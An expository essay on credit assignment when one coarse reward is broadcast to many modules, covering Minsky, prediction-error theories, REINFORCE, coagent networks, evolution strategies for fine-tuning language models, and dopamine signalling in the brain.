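# Coarse Reward Signals and Detailed Credit Assignment in Learners Made of Many Parts

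## Rewards, credit and learners made of parts

Reinforcement learning, a branch of both psychology and machine learning, is the study of learners that improve by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. Most such learners consist of parts. A brain has regions, an artificial neural network has units, and a program built on a language model may pass a task through several steps. A part with its own inputs, outputs and adjustable settings is called a module. Anyone who trains a learner made of modules has to decide what feedback to give each one, and the simplest choice is to send them all the same number.

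Suppose a robot that waits at tables in a café has three modules. Its vision module turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, its route-planning module uses the list to plan a path across the room, and its gripping module sets the force of the fingers on a glass. The robot drops a glass and receives a reward of −1. The instruction "grip harder" might help the gripping module, but the other two couldn't use it, because the vision module doesn't control any force and the planner only has penalties for patches of floor. All three modules can use the −1, but it doesn't show which one was at fault.

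Feedback that conveys only how well things went is a coarse signal. Rich feedback also identifies the part, step or change at issue. Broadcasting a signal means sending the same one to every module.

The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, often with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that a delivered glass brings +1 and a dropped one −1, and that the robot delivers nine glasses in ten. Setting off with a full glass then has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. For reward, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) defines it as the reward received minus the reward predicted, so this robot's error is +0.2 for a delivery and −1.8 for a drop. A robot that drops every second glass has an expected reward of 0, so its error for a drop is only −1.

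When events unfold over time, the usual formula for the error is δ = r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the new situation and V(s) is the value of the old one. De Font Reaulx illustrates it with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. The sound has no value yet, so δ is 1, and the value of the sound goes up. For the waiter, a wobble halfway across the room might cut the expected value from 0.8 to 0.1. That produces an error of −0.7 before anything has broken, and the crash then adds another −1.1.

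A learner that receives such numbers faces the credit assignment problem. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) describes someone who has a task, a strategy made of interacting pieces, and some feedback on how well things are going. The pieces can be rules, people or the parts of a network. Credit assignment is the problem of using the feedback to improve the strategy.

Structural credit assignment divides credit among the parts of a learner, here vision, planning and gripping. Temporal credit assignment divides it among decisions made at different times. For example, the glass may have slipped at the kitchen door because, twenty seconds earlier, the planner picked the route with a raised threshold. A learner can solve either problem without solving the other. It could trace the slip to a decision made twenty seconds earlier without identifying which module caused it.

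### Three ways for a signal to be richer

A designer who finds the bare −1 too meagre can enrich it in three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

The signal can have more possible values. The café owner might grade each trip from 0 to 1,000, taking marks off for spilled drops and slow service. This separates a near miss from a disaster, but all three modules still get the same grade.

The owner can also send a separate message to each part, such as −1 to the gripping module and 0 to the others. Each message is as crude as before, but together they settle the structural question of which part was responsible.

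The signal can instead be a description, such as "the fingers pressed with two newtons too little force". A description specifies a state of affairs or a change to make, while a grade only ranks the result.

Information theory puts a ceiling on what the number of possible values can buy. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, explains Claude Shannon's measure, entropy, as the average uncertainty about which signal will come. It is greater when there are more possible signals and when their probabilities are closer to equal. For a signal S whose n values have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy in bits is

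H(S) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) ≤ log₂(Σ pᵢ · 1/pᵢ) = log₂ n.

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The information that S carries about anything else cannot exceed the entropy of S, so a signal with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. It reaches that limit only when all n values are equally likely.

For the robot waiter, "delivered" or "dropped" carries at most one bit per trip. If it drops one tray in ten, the signal carries about 0.47 bits, and if it drops one in a hundred, about 0.08, so each trip provides less information as the robot improves. Identifying the one faulty module among three equally likely candidates takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Among a thousand, it takes about 10. At 0.47 bits a trip, even a learner that used all the information would need at least 22 trips, and real learners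 use much less of it.

The bound concerns a signal's capacity, which is a poor guide to its content. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could hide a fault code in its last decimals, but the code is useless unless some module can decode it. Yet a single bit can tell the gripping module to tighten or loosen, if it goes to that module alone and the designer has fixed its meaning beforehand. So the reason to expect shared signals to be poor in content must be something other than the number of bits.

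### The argument for a content-poor shared signal

One such reason is an argument with four premises:

1. The modules of a learner represent different things, and none has access to the terms that the others use.
2. A message that tells a module what to change must be in that module's terms.
3. The sender cannot work out such a message for every module.
4. Any module that keeps a record of what it just did can use the information that things went better or worse than expected.

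It follows that a message shared by all will be an evaluation and little more.

The picture of modules without a common vocabulary comes mostly from Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of small, simple processes that he called agents. In the "Learning and Memory" section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) says that the agencies that move our legs have no concern with whether we are walking home or to work, and that the agents involved with destinations have no information about individual muscles. His section on exploitation adds that the parts still get by, each using the others for what they seem to do, as people use machines without knowing what is inside. He relies on everyday observation rather than experiments. In his section on internal communication, for example, he notes that we cannot put into words how we balance on a bicycle. This shows that the parts of the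 brain behind speech have little access to the parts behind balance, but it leaves open whether some signal in the brain could carry a detailed correction to the balancing parts.

A message telling a module what to change must be in the module's own terms, almost by definition, because it has to pick out one of the module's settings. "Grip harder" picks out no setting in a planner. Minsky adds that the problem is worse for small agents. In discussing communication among agents, he says that an agent that only fetches things is too specialised to interpret a request to get an apple and put it in a pail. He argues that simpler languages are harder to translate, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that anything another agent does will correspond to them.

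The claim about the sender rests on two separate obstacles. The first is the sender's ignorance of the parts. Minsky asks which agents could be "wise enough to guess what changes should then be made" when millions of them have taken part in solving a problem, and finds no good candidate at the top or at the bottom. The second obstacle would remain even if the sender could see every setting. As Demski observes, a learner that acts gets feedback only on what it did. The fingers pressed with five newtons and the glass fell, and nobody saw what six newtons would have done. Prediction is easier in this respect because the data include the right answer. If the vision module put the glass at 40 centimetres, and the hand met it at 38, the correct distance is known. The claim about the sender depends on the particular learner more than the other premises do, because some senders know a good deal about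 the parts they train.

The claim that any module can use an evaluation needs a mechanism. Let each module keep an eligibility, meaning its own record of what it just did, and let it change its setting by

change = step size × prediction error × eligibility.

Suppose the gripping module varies its force a little from trip to trip, and on the failed trip it pressed with 0.5 newtons less than usual. Its eligibility is −0.5 and the prediction error is −1.8. With a step size of 0.1, the usual force changes by 0.1 × (−1.8) × (−0.5) = +0.09 newtons. The module now grips harder without receiving an instruction to do so, because it combined the broadcast error with its own record of how its force had varied. If the force had not varied, the eligibility would have been zero and the usual force would not have changed.

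The planner applies the same rule and lowers its preference for the route it took, even though the route may not have been at fault. According to Demski, learning can still work if the learner meets the same situations repeatedly. When every action before a reward shares in it, bad actions will sometimes get credit, but these errors are noise and should cancel out over many trials. The cancelling can also erase what the learner should have learned, as it did in Minsky's early learning machine Snarc, where rewarded good and bad decisions tended to offset one another.

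Together, the premises support a conclusion about what every module can use, which is weaker than a conclusion about what a sender can broadcast. The owner could send "−1, and grip harder" to all three modules without harm if vision and planning discarded the second half. Such a broadcast would be possible but inefficient, because most recipients would have no use for the extra words, and with thousands of modules nearly all of any detailed broadcast would be wasted.

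A message can suit every part without being a grade. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, proposed that a mind made of modules, which they define as self-contained processors each with its own goal, has two systems of internal communication. One sends structured messages that call up particular processes and pass them data. The other sends cruder, evolutionarily older signals with no internal symbolic structure, which spread through the whole system and, like hormones, put it into a certain mode. The paper lists five modes: happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust. A choice among five signals carries at most 2.3 bits. These signals are a close precedent for the content-poor broadcast, except that they switch priorities rather than adjust settings. The anxiety signal is an instruction as well as an evaluation, because it makes the system stop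 and watch for danger. The phrase "little more" should leave room for a few general commands of this kind.

There are also several ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. One is that a sender may be able to compute every part's error. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backwards through the connections to find how a small change in each would have altered the final error. Demski credits it with turning global feedback into local feedback in a theoretically sound way.

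A learner might instead acquire a way to translate a coarse reward into detailed credit. Demski's example is a firm whose profits fall. The profit figure is one number, but the managers have a model of the business, so they can trace the fall to weak sales or high production costs, and from there to a particular product. They may also conclude that the economy is to blame and change nothing. Minsky holds that translation requires the two sides to have something in common. He thinks people can communicate because they can use examples to point to structures the listener already has.

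Designers can also send modules separate messages, even very crude ones, instead of a shared one. Some modules perhaps should not receive the reward at all. The vision module can learn from the difference between where it estimated the glass to be and where the glass turned out to be. Demski suggests that learners may need a protected predictive part like this, trained only for accuracy, because rewards for success could corrupt its predictions.

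### What a prediction error is about

A signal with little content still represents something. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2014) set out to specify exactly what, taking as the main case the signal sent by dopamine neurons in the midbrain. A metarepresentation, in Shea's sense, is a representation whose correctness depends on the content of another representation. For example, the remark "That is more than I meant to spend", made about a price tag, is a metarepresentation because it concerns the price on the tag, whereas a remark that the tag is printed in blue ink is not, because it concerns the tag but not its content.

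Shea argues that reward prediction errors qualify too, and that they have two sorts of content. The indicative content is that the learner's estimate of an action's reward differs from the current feedback, and by how much. The imperative content is to revise that estimate up or down in proportion. For the waiter, an error of −1.8 means that the estimate of 0.8 was 1.8 too high on this occasion and should come down, to 0.62 if the step size is 0.1. The error has no content about fingers, floors or images.

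Shea's account implies that whether a signal is coarse or rich depends on the recipient as well as on the signal. The prediction error is rich feedback for the part of the learner that stores the expected reward, because it is in that part's own terms and gives both the direction and the size of the change. The same number is a coarse signal for the gripping module, which must supply the rest of the information it needs from its own record.

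Figdor objects to the word "representation" and treats prediction errors as evaluations, with a content along the lines of "Discrepancy of this size in this direction". They are not meant to match the world in the way that a belief is, but they can still be wrong. If the true discrepancy is −1.8 and the signal is −2.5, the signal is what Figdor calls a pessimistic misevaluation, and it may cause whatever receives it to overcorrect. In a broadcast, every module would receive the same exaggerated signal at once.

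Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, side with Shea and extend the account to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own input and passes the errors up a hierarchy of models. These errors can concern anything a model predicts, whereas the signal in Shea's case concerns only expected reward. The extension depends on the brain containing such hierarchies, which they do not regard as settled.

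The disagreement matters less for credit assignment than for the philosophy of mind. Both sides take the signal's content to be the size and direction of a gap between expectation and feedback. On both accounts, if the expectation is about reward for the learner as a whole, the signal contains no information about which module caused the gap.

### Whether one number can express a goal

A better-known debate about single numbers concerns a different question. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They defined reward as one number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

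Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that rewards should be vectors, with a separate number for each objective. Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose the café owner wants the robot to be fast and to be careful with the glasses, and its three ways of working score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and care. An owner who wants some of each every evening will choose (4, 4). Maximising a weighted sum never leads to that choice, because when the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5. A single number cannot represent some preferences, such as refusing to trade any risk of breakage for any gain in speed. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent which sees the objectives separately can adapt almost at once when their relative importance changes. They also argue that training a highly capable agent on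 one number raises the risk of unsafe behaviour.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one number suffices. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, that is, over sequences of observations and actions, including gambles among them. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of rational choice:

- Any two options are comparable, though the verdict may be indifference.
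- Preferences do not run in circles.
- Mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Between a better and a worse option there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given middling one.

Their fifth condition is new. Putting the same event in front of two histories must multiply the difference in worth between them by a factor that depends only on that event. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ for each event t such that the worth of any history h obeys

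u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The owner who will accept no risk of breakage for speed violates the condition about gambles. An owner who scores each evening by the lower of its speed and care totals satisfies the four classical axioms but not the new one. Evenings with totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both worth nothing. One more fast trip at the start of each adds nothing to the first, which becomes (2, 0), but raises the second to (1, 1), which is worth 1. Bowling and colleagues note that a single number could still express this goal if each reward were the change in total worth so far, but whoever computes it may then have to remember the entire history.

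All of this concerns what the reward stands for, whereas credit assignment concerns how each of the three modules should change in response to it. A reward of −1 for each broken glass may express the owner's wishes perfectly, but it does not determine whether the gripping module or the planner should change. A vector of rewards does not remove that difficulty. If the robot receives −1 for breakage and 0 for speed, the designer may guess that the grip was at fault, but the robot would have received the same two numbers if the planner had chosen a route with a raised threshold.

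## Networks in which every unit hears the same number

In 1951 Minsky built the Snarc, a learning machine with forty agents, each connected more or less at random to several others. According to *Reinforcement and Reward*, a reward after each success made every agent more likely to arouse the same neighbours again. One of the Snarc's tasks was to find a path through a maze while avoiding a predator. It learned easy problems quickly but never learned hard ones. In a complicated maze, the same agent might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at another, and the reward for a successful run strengthened both choices. Minsky did not think changing how far back the reward reached would solve this, because a reward that covers only the last few moments can teach only short tasks, while one that covers a longer period strengthens more bad moves and erases earlier learning.

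In the 1950s, Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had a related doubt about programs that play games such as chess. Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, quotes Newell's view that it is "extremely doubtful" whether "win, lose or draw" contains enough information about a whole game for a program to learn from it. A result with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits, and a chess player makes dozens of moves. Newell proposed dividing the game into subgoals and reinforcing each one the program achieves, so that every game yields many signals.

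Later mathematics largely answers Minsky's complaint about credit for bad choices and puts numbers on Newell's doubt.

### A rule that is right on average

Ronald Williams proposed the rule known as REINFORCE in 1992. It applies to a network of units that choose their outputs at random. Unit i has adjustable numbers wᵢ, called weights, and when it receives the input xᵢ it produces the output yᵢ with probability πᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ, wᵢ). Let P(y) be the probability of a complete set of outputs y, and R(y) the reward that those outputs earn. The expected reward is

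J = Σ P(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible sets of outputs. A small change in wᵢ alters the probabilities but not the reward attached to each set of outputs. Since the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of ln P,

∂J/∂wᵢ = Σ R(y) ∂P(y)/∂wᵢ = Σ P(y) R(y) ∂ln P(y)/∂wᵢ.

P(y) is a product with one probability for each unit, so its logarithm is a sum, and only one term of that sum contains wᵢ. Therefore

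∂J/∂wᵢ = E[R · eᵢ], with eᵢ = ∂ln πᵢ/∂wᵢ,

where E stands for the average over trials. The factor eᵢ is the unit's eligibility. The unit can work it out from its own input, output and weights, and the rest of the network enters the formula only through R.

The average eligibility is zero, because the probabilities of a unit's outputs always add up to 1 and so their derivatives add up to 0. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as b does not depend on what the unit just did. The usual choice is the average reward, which gives

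change in wᵢ = α (R − b) eᵢ,

where α is the step size. This is the rule that the café robot's gripping module used, with R − b as the prediction error. The derivation adds a guarantee that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest.

The simplest unit either fires, with probability p, or stays silent. Its eligibility is (1 − p) times its input when it fires and −p times its input when it does not. *Reinforcement learning with a network of spiking agents* (Aenugu, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) derives this for model neurons. Suppose p is 0.3, the input is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the reward is 2 above the baseline. The weight rises by 0.14 if the unit fired and falls by 0.06 if it was silent. If the unit has no influence on the reward, these changes cancel over many trials, because 0.3 × 0.14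 equals 0.7 × 0.06.

A bad turn in the Snarc's maze would still get credit under this rule whenever the run succeeded. But runs with the bad turn succeed less often than runs without it, so over many runs its average credit is negative. Averaging works only if the agent's input when the turn is good differs from its input when the turn is bad. If the input is the same, no setting of the agent's weights can separate the two cases.

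### Parts of different kinds

The derivation doesn't require the units to be alike. Philip Thomas and Andrew Barto used this in 2011 to develop the theory of coagent networks. A coagent is a part that runs its own reinforcement-learning algorithm and treats everything outside itself, including the other coagents, as its environment. In the café robot, the planner could sample routes from one distribution while the gripping module sampled forces from another. The planner would treat a weak grip as part of its environment, just as it would a slippery floor.

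The coagent theorem states that if each part follows the gradient that it would compute in this narrow setting, the whole network follows the gradient of expected reward. In symbols, ∇J = (Δ₁, …, Δₘ) for m coagents, with

Δᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∂ln πᵢ/∂θᵢ].

Here θᵢ are the settings of coagent i, γ is the discount factor and Gₜ is the total discounted reward from time t on. Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, gave the first complete proof. They pointed out that the 2011 proof covered only two coagents and never showed that the environment it defined was the one a coagent faces.

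The theorem has several conditions:

- The coagents share no settings.
- Each coagent chooses its output at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with its own settings.
- Every coagent learns from the reward of the whole network, and its estimate of its own gradient is right on average.
- The settings stay fixed while the coagents collect the experience for an update.
- What happens next in the world depends only on its present state and the network's action.

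Under these conditions, one coagent can be a single unit and another a deep network that uses backpropagation internally. Kostas and colleagues also extended the theorem to networks with loops and to parts that act at different rates. If a part acts rarely, it updates only for the moments when it acted, but it must count the rewards that arrived in between. *Coagent Networks* (2023) adds that such parts could run on separate processors, or on computers connected by the internet.

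The theorem makes precise the earlier claim that modules without a common vocabulary can all learn from an evaluation alone. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and some technical assumptions hold, the gradient goes to zero, so the network approaches a point where no small change helps. A very different setting of its parameters might still do much better. The theorem also gives no bound on how long this takes.

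### What the averaging costs

A simple example shows how the time grows with the number of units. Each of N units independently outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the number of 1s. Switching one unit from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the reward. Each unit's output has a variance of 1/4, so the other N − 1 units add noise with a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2.

Suppose that a unit compares the average reward on trials when it output 1 with the average on trials when it output 0. After T trials, each average rests on about T/2 of them, and the standard error of the difference is

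√[(N − 1)/4 · 2/T + (N − 1)/4 · 2/T] = √[(N − 1)/T].

The effect of 1 equals two standard errors when T = 4(N − 1), which is 400 trials for 101 units and 40,000 for 10,001. These are totals for the network, because all the units learn from the same trials. A unit that received only its own contribution would need two trials, one for each output. Difference rewards are meant to give each unit a number like this.

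With 101 units the average reward is 50.5, and REINFORCE with that baseline needs the same 400 trials. Without a baseline it needs about 41,000, because each unit multiplies its eligibility by the entire reward, most of which is the same on every trial.

This task is easier than most because the coins' contributions add up. If the reward came only when all 20 units output 1, it would arrive about once in a million trials, and the units would learn nothing until then. Chess is closer to this second case, since a good move may be worth nothing without the right move after it.

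Aenugu and colleagues found the same noise in networks of model neurons that all received the same prediction error, and tried to reduce it by changing the architecture. In one design, each neuron influenced only a few neurons in the next layer. In another, ten networks jointly chose each action, and a network that had favoured a different action received the error with its sign reversed. Sparse wiring and larger groups of networks both sped up learning on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. These were toy problems, and the researchers expected harder ones to need stronger methods of reducing the noise.

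### A separate error for every unit

Backpropagation avoids the noise by calculating each unit's influence instead of estimating it from trials. Suppose a network's final output is 0.2 too low, and two hidden units feed that output through weights of 0.5 and −2. If the units respond linearly, the first unit's error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the second's is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so the first unit's output should rise and the second's should fall. Each unit multiplies its error by its inputs to get its weight changes, and passes the error back to the previous layer. If the coin-flipping units had smoothly adjustable outputs instead, this procedure would calculate every unit's effect in a single trial.

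Backpropagation has requirements that broadcasting the same number to every unit does not. Every step from a weight to the final score must have a derivative, which rules out random on-or-off choices inside the network and abrupt events outside it, such as a glass breaking. The network also needs a return path that carries a different number to each unit, calculated using the weights along the way. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain has such a path, though there is some evidence of tailored teaching signals in the cortex.

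Werfel, Xie and Seung (2005), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Linear Feedforward Networks*, calculated how much more slowly a network learns without a return path. They compared three ways of training a single layer of linear units. Gradient descent uses the exact error of each output. Node perturbation adds a little noise to each unit's output and broadcasts the resulting change in the total error, and each unit adjusts its weights using that number, its own noise and its inputs. Weight perturbation adds noise to each weight separately.

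With the best step size for each method, node perturbation was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, node perturbation would be 100 times slower than gradient descent, and weight perturbation 100,000 times slower. Node perturbation is faster than weight perturbation because it only has to estimate how each unit's output should change, and the weight changes can then be calculated using the unit's inputs. Werfel and colleagues warned that the exact factors depend on the problem, including the distribution of inputs.

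In this analysis, the penalty for weight perturbation equals the number of weights, so training a language model with 7 billion weights this way should be hopeless.

### Thirty scores for billions of weights

Work on language models since 2025 contradicts that prediction, at least for fine-tuning, which means further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The method is a form of weight perturbation called evolution strategies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version. Each round creates 30 variants of the model by adding a small random number to every weight. Each variant answers a batch of problems and receives one score. The program then subtracts the average of the 30 scores and divides by their standard deviation, which turns the scores into standardised scores Z₁ to Z₃₀. If εₖ is the list of random numbers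 in variant k, the update is

change in weights = (α/30) Σ Zₖ εₖ.

Every weight thus receives the same 30 numbers and combines them with its own record of how it varied. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives rules of this type with the same logarithm step as REINFORCE, except that the weights themselves are the random outputs. Computers that divide up the work can regenerate the random numbers from a shared seed, so they only have to exchange scores.

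Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen and LLaMA models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a task in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard policy-gradient methods for language models. PPO and GRPO also learn from one score per answer, but they vary the model's words instead of its weights and use backpropagation to turn the score into weight changes. The comparison is therefore largely between two ways of assigning structural credit from equally coarse rewards.

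Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, repeated the comparison with GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights. They added tests in mathematics and chemistry, as well as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best of the policy-gradient results in the fifth column.

| Source | Model | Task | Before | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies |
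|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Countdown | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 7B | Countdown | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 1B | Countdown | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Countdown | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 74.0 |
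| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 |

In the first study, all methods evaluated the same number of training problems. The policy-gradient methods had the advantage of being tuned separately for each model, while evolution strategies used the same settings for all of them. In the second study, the scores for evolution strategies come from 300 rounds. With only 100 rounds, the method was still ahead on three tasks but trailed on chemistry, with 68.1% against 74.9%. The models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how the methods would compare on the largest ones.

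### Directions that matter

Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights, so it was surprising that 30 variants were enough. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain it by splitting each random change into two components. One lies along the gradient, and the other is at right angles to it and has no first-order effect on the score. If the score varies linearly with the weights, a variant's standardised score equals the size of its component along the gradient. Good variants then pull the model towards themselves and bad ones push it away, and both help. For K variants and d weights, the averaged update has

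- useful movement of α, however many variants there are
- irrelevant movement of α √[(d − 1)/K].

With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the model moves about 15,000 units (the square root of 7 billion divided by 30) in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in the direction of improvement.

Whether this does any harm depends on the curvature of the score. In a flat direction, the model can drift without its score changing. In a curved direction, drift lowers the score. Dailey and colleagues find that when measurement noise and the curvature's effect on the scores are small, the expected gain from one update is roughly

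α‖g‖ − α² C/(2K),

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the gradient and C is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

This formula also shows why the earlier prediction failed. The best step size is α = K‖g‖/C, which makes the gain K‖g‖²/(2C). An exact gradient step of the best length gains ‖g‖²/(2c), where c is the curvature along the gradient. Evolution strategies therefore need about C/(Kc) times as many updates. If all d directions are equally curved, then C = dc and the factor is d/K. With one score at a time, K = 1 and the factor is the number of weights, which agrees with Werfel and colleagues. But if only r directions are curved and the rest are flat, the factor is r/K. With 30 variants, the factor would be 233 million if 7 billion directions were curved, but only 10 if 300 were. When r is close to K, the approximation breaks down and the update is nearly as good as a gradient step.

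So the relevant quantity is the number of directions in which a change affects the score, and there is evidence that this number is small in fine-tuning. When Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain from a single update rose with population size and levelled off at a population of about 30. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined settings could work as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a model that learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

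Hoy and colleagues measured how far the weights drifted. If nearly all directions are flat, the weights should follow a random walk, and their squared distance from the start after T updates should be α²Td/K. With a step size α of 0.00075, T = 100 updates, d = 4 billion weights and K = 30 variants, the predicted distance is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. The GRPO model had moved a distance of 1. This is strong evidence that most directions are flat, but the measurement is not precise enough to show whether the others number in the hundreds or the millions.

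Even with this flatness, the variants themselves can do poorly. In the Sudoku runs of Dailey and colleagues, all 30 variants scored below the unmodified model for long periods, yet the averaged update improved it. In so many dimensions, the random changes all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by a similar amount. Subtracting the average removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to the gradient. If the original model scores 80 and the variants score between 60 and 64, the variants at 64 still indicate which direction to move the model. Smaller random changes produced better variants but slower learning, because fine-grained irregularities in the score then obscured the differences due to the gradient.

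*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable at this scale because random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the useful one and repeated updates carry the model far from its starting point. It proposes searching a small space built from directions already known to reduce the error. The geometry is correct, and the drift that Hoy and colleagues measured confirms it. But the scores in the table are hard to reconcile with "ineffective", and the formula for the expected gain shows why nearly perpendicular directions need not prevent learning.

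The claim of instability has more support. Hoy and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 rounds for each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. With 300 rounds per task, evolution strategies also caused clear losses on the tasks the model had learned earlier. Moving the weights in a direction that is flat for Countdown may affect other abilities, and broadcasting a Countdown score cannot prevent this. On a test of following instructions, however, the model trained by evolution strategies gained 2.2 points, while the GRPO model lost 1.3.

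Coarse scores also require a minimum population size. When each answer is either right or wrong, two variants can get the same score, and comparing them then provides no learning signal. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers pairs of variants with opposite random changes. If a fraction q of pairs tie, the chance that n pairs all tie is qⁿ, so keeping that chance at or below 5% requires n ≥ ln 0.05/ln q. That is 29 pairs if 90% tie, and 299 if 99% do. The paper recommends measuring q on about 200 pairs before training.

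The small number of important directions may be a product of earlier training with richer feedback. *Neural Thickets* suggests that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, leaves a model in a broad region where most changes do little harm. During pretraining, backpropagation gives every weight its own correction, based on the word that actually came next. Sarkar and colleagues found that evolution strategies needed large populations for pretraining. They trained an integer-only language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 variants per update. It needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of test text, compared with 3.58 for a more conventional model trained by backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. An easy task may need far fewer variants, even from scratch. Dailey and colleagues trained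 a randomly initialised network of 60,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits with only 16 variants.

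## Dopamine as a teaching signal in the mammalian brain

Engineers chose to give every unit in those networks the same number. The mammalian brain may have a similar arrangement based on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Most of the dopamine in the forebrain comes from two neighbouring clusters of neurons in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run mainly to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. Since the 1990s, the leading theory has been that these neurons broadcast a reward prediction error.

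### The classic account

Recordings from awake monkeys in the 1980s and early 1990s showed that dopamine neurons fire briefly in response to food, fluids and novel stimuli. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this firing pattern closely matched a prediction error that computer scientists already used in reinforcement learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing rate did not change when a fully expected reward arrived.

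This temporal-difference error is the one that the café robot computed when the glass wobbled, with a discount factor added:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a light comes on for one second, a second of darkness follows, and then a monkey gets a squirt of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let each error change the value of the situation that just ended by half the error. The monkey cannot tell when the next trial will begin, so the value of the time before the light stays near 0. The errors are as follows.

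| Trial | Light comes on | Light goes off | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, and this gives the dark interval a value of 0.5. On the second trial, the change from light to darkness therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Over further trials the error moves back to the light, which is the earliest event that predicts the juice.

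Montague and Berns (2002), in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, describe a task in which two cues preceded a juice reward. When the second cue always came one second after the first, trained monkeys' dopamine neurons responded only to the first. When the delay varied between 1.5 and 3 seconds, they responded to both, because the timing of the second cue was unpredictable. The temporal-difference model reproduced both results.

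Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off, made causal tests possible. An animal that already knows that a tone predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue later presented with the tone. The standard explanation is that the food no longer produces an error. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to make them learn about the second cue. In other experiments, inhibiting the neurons had the same effect as a negative error.

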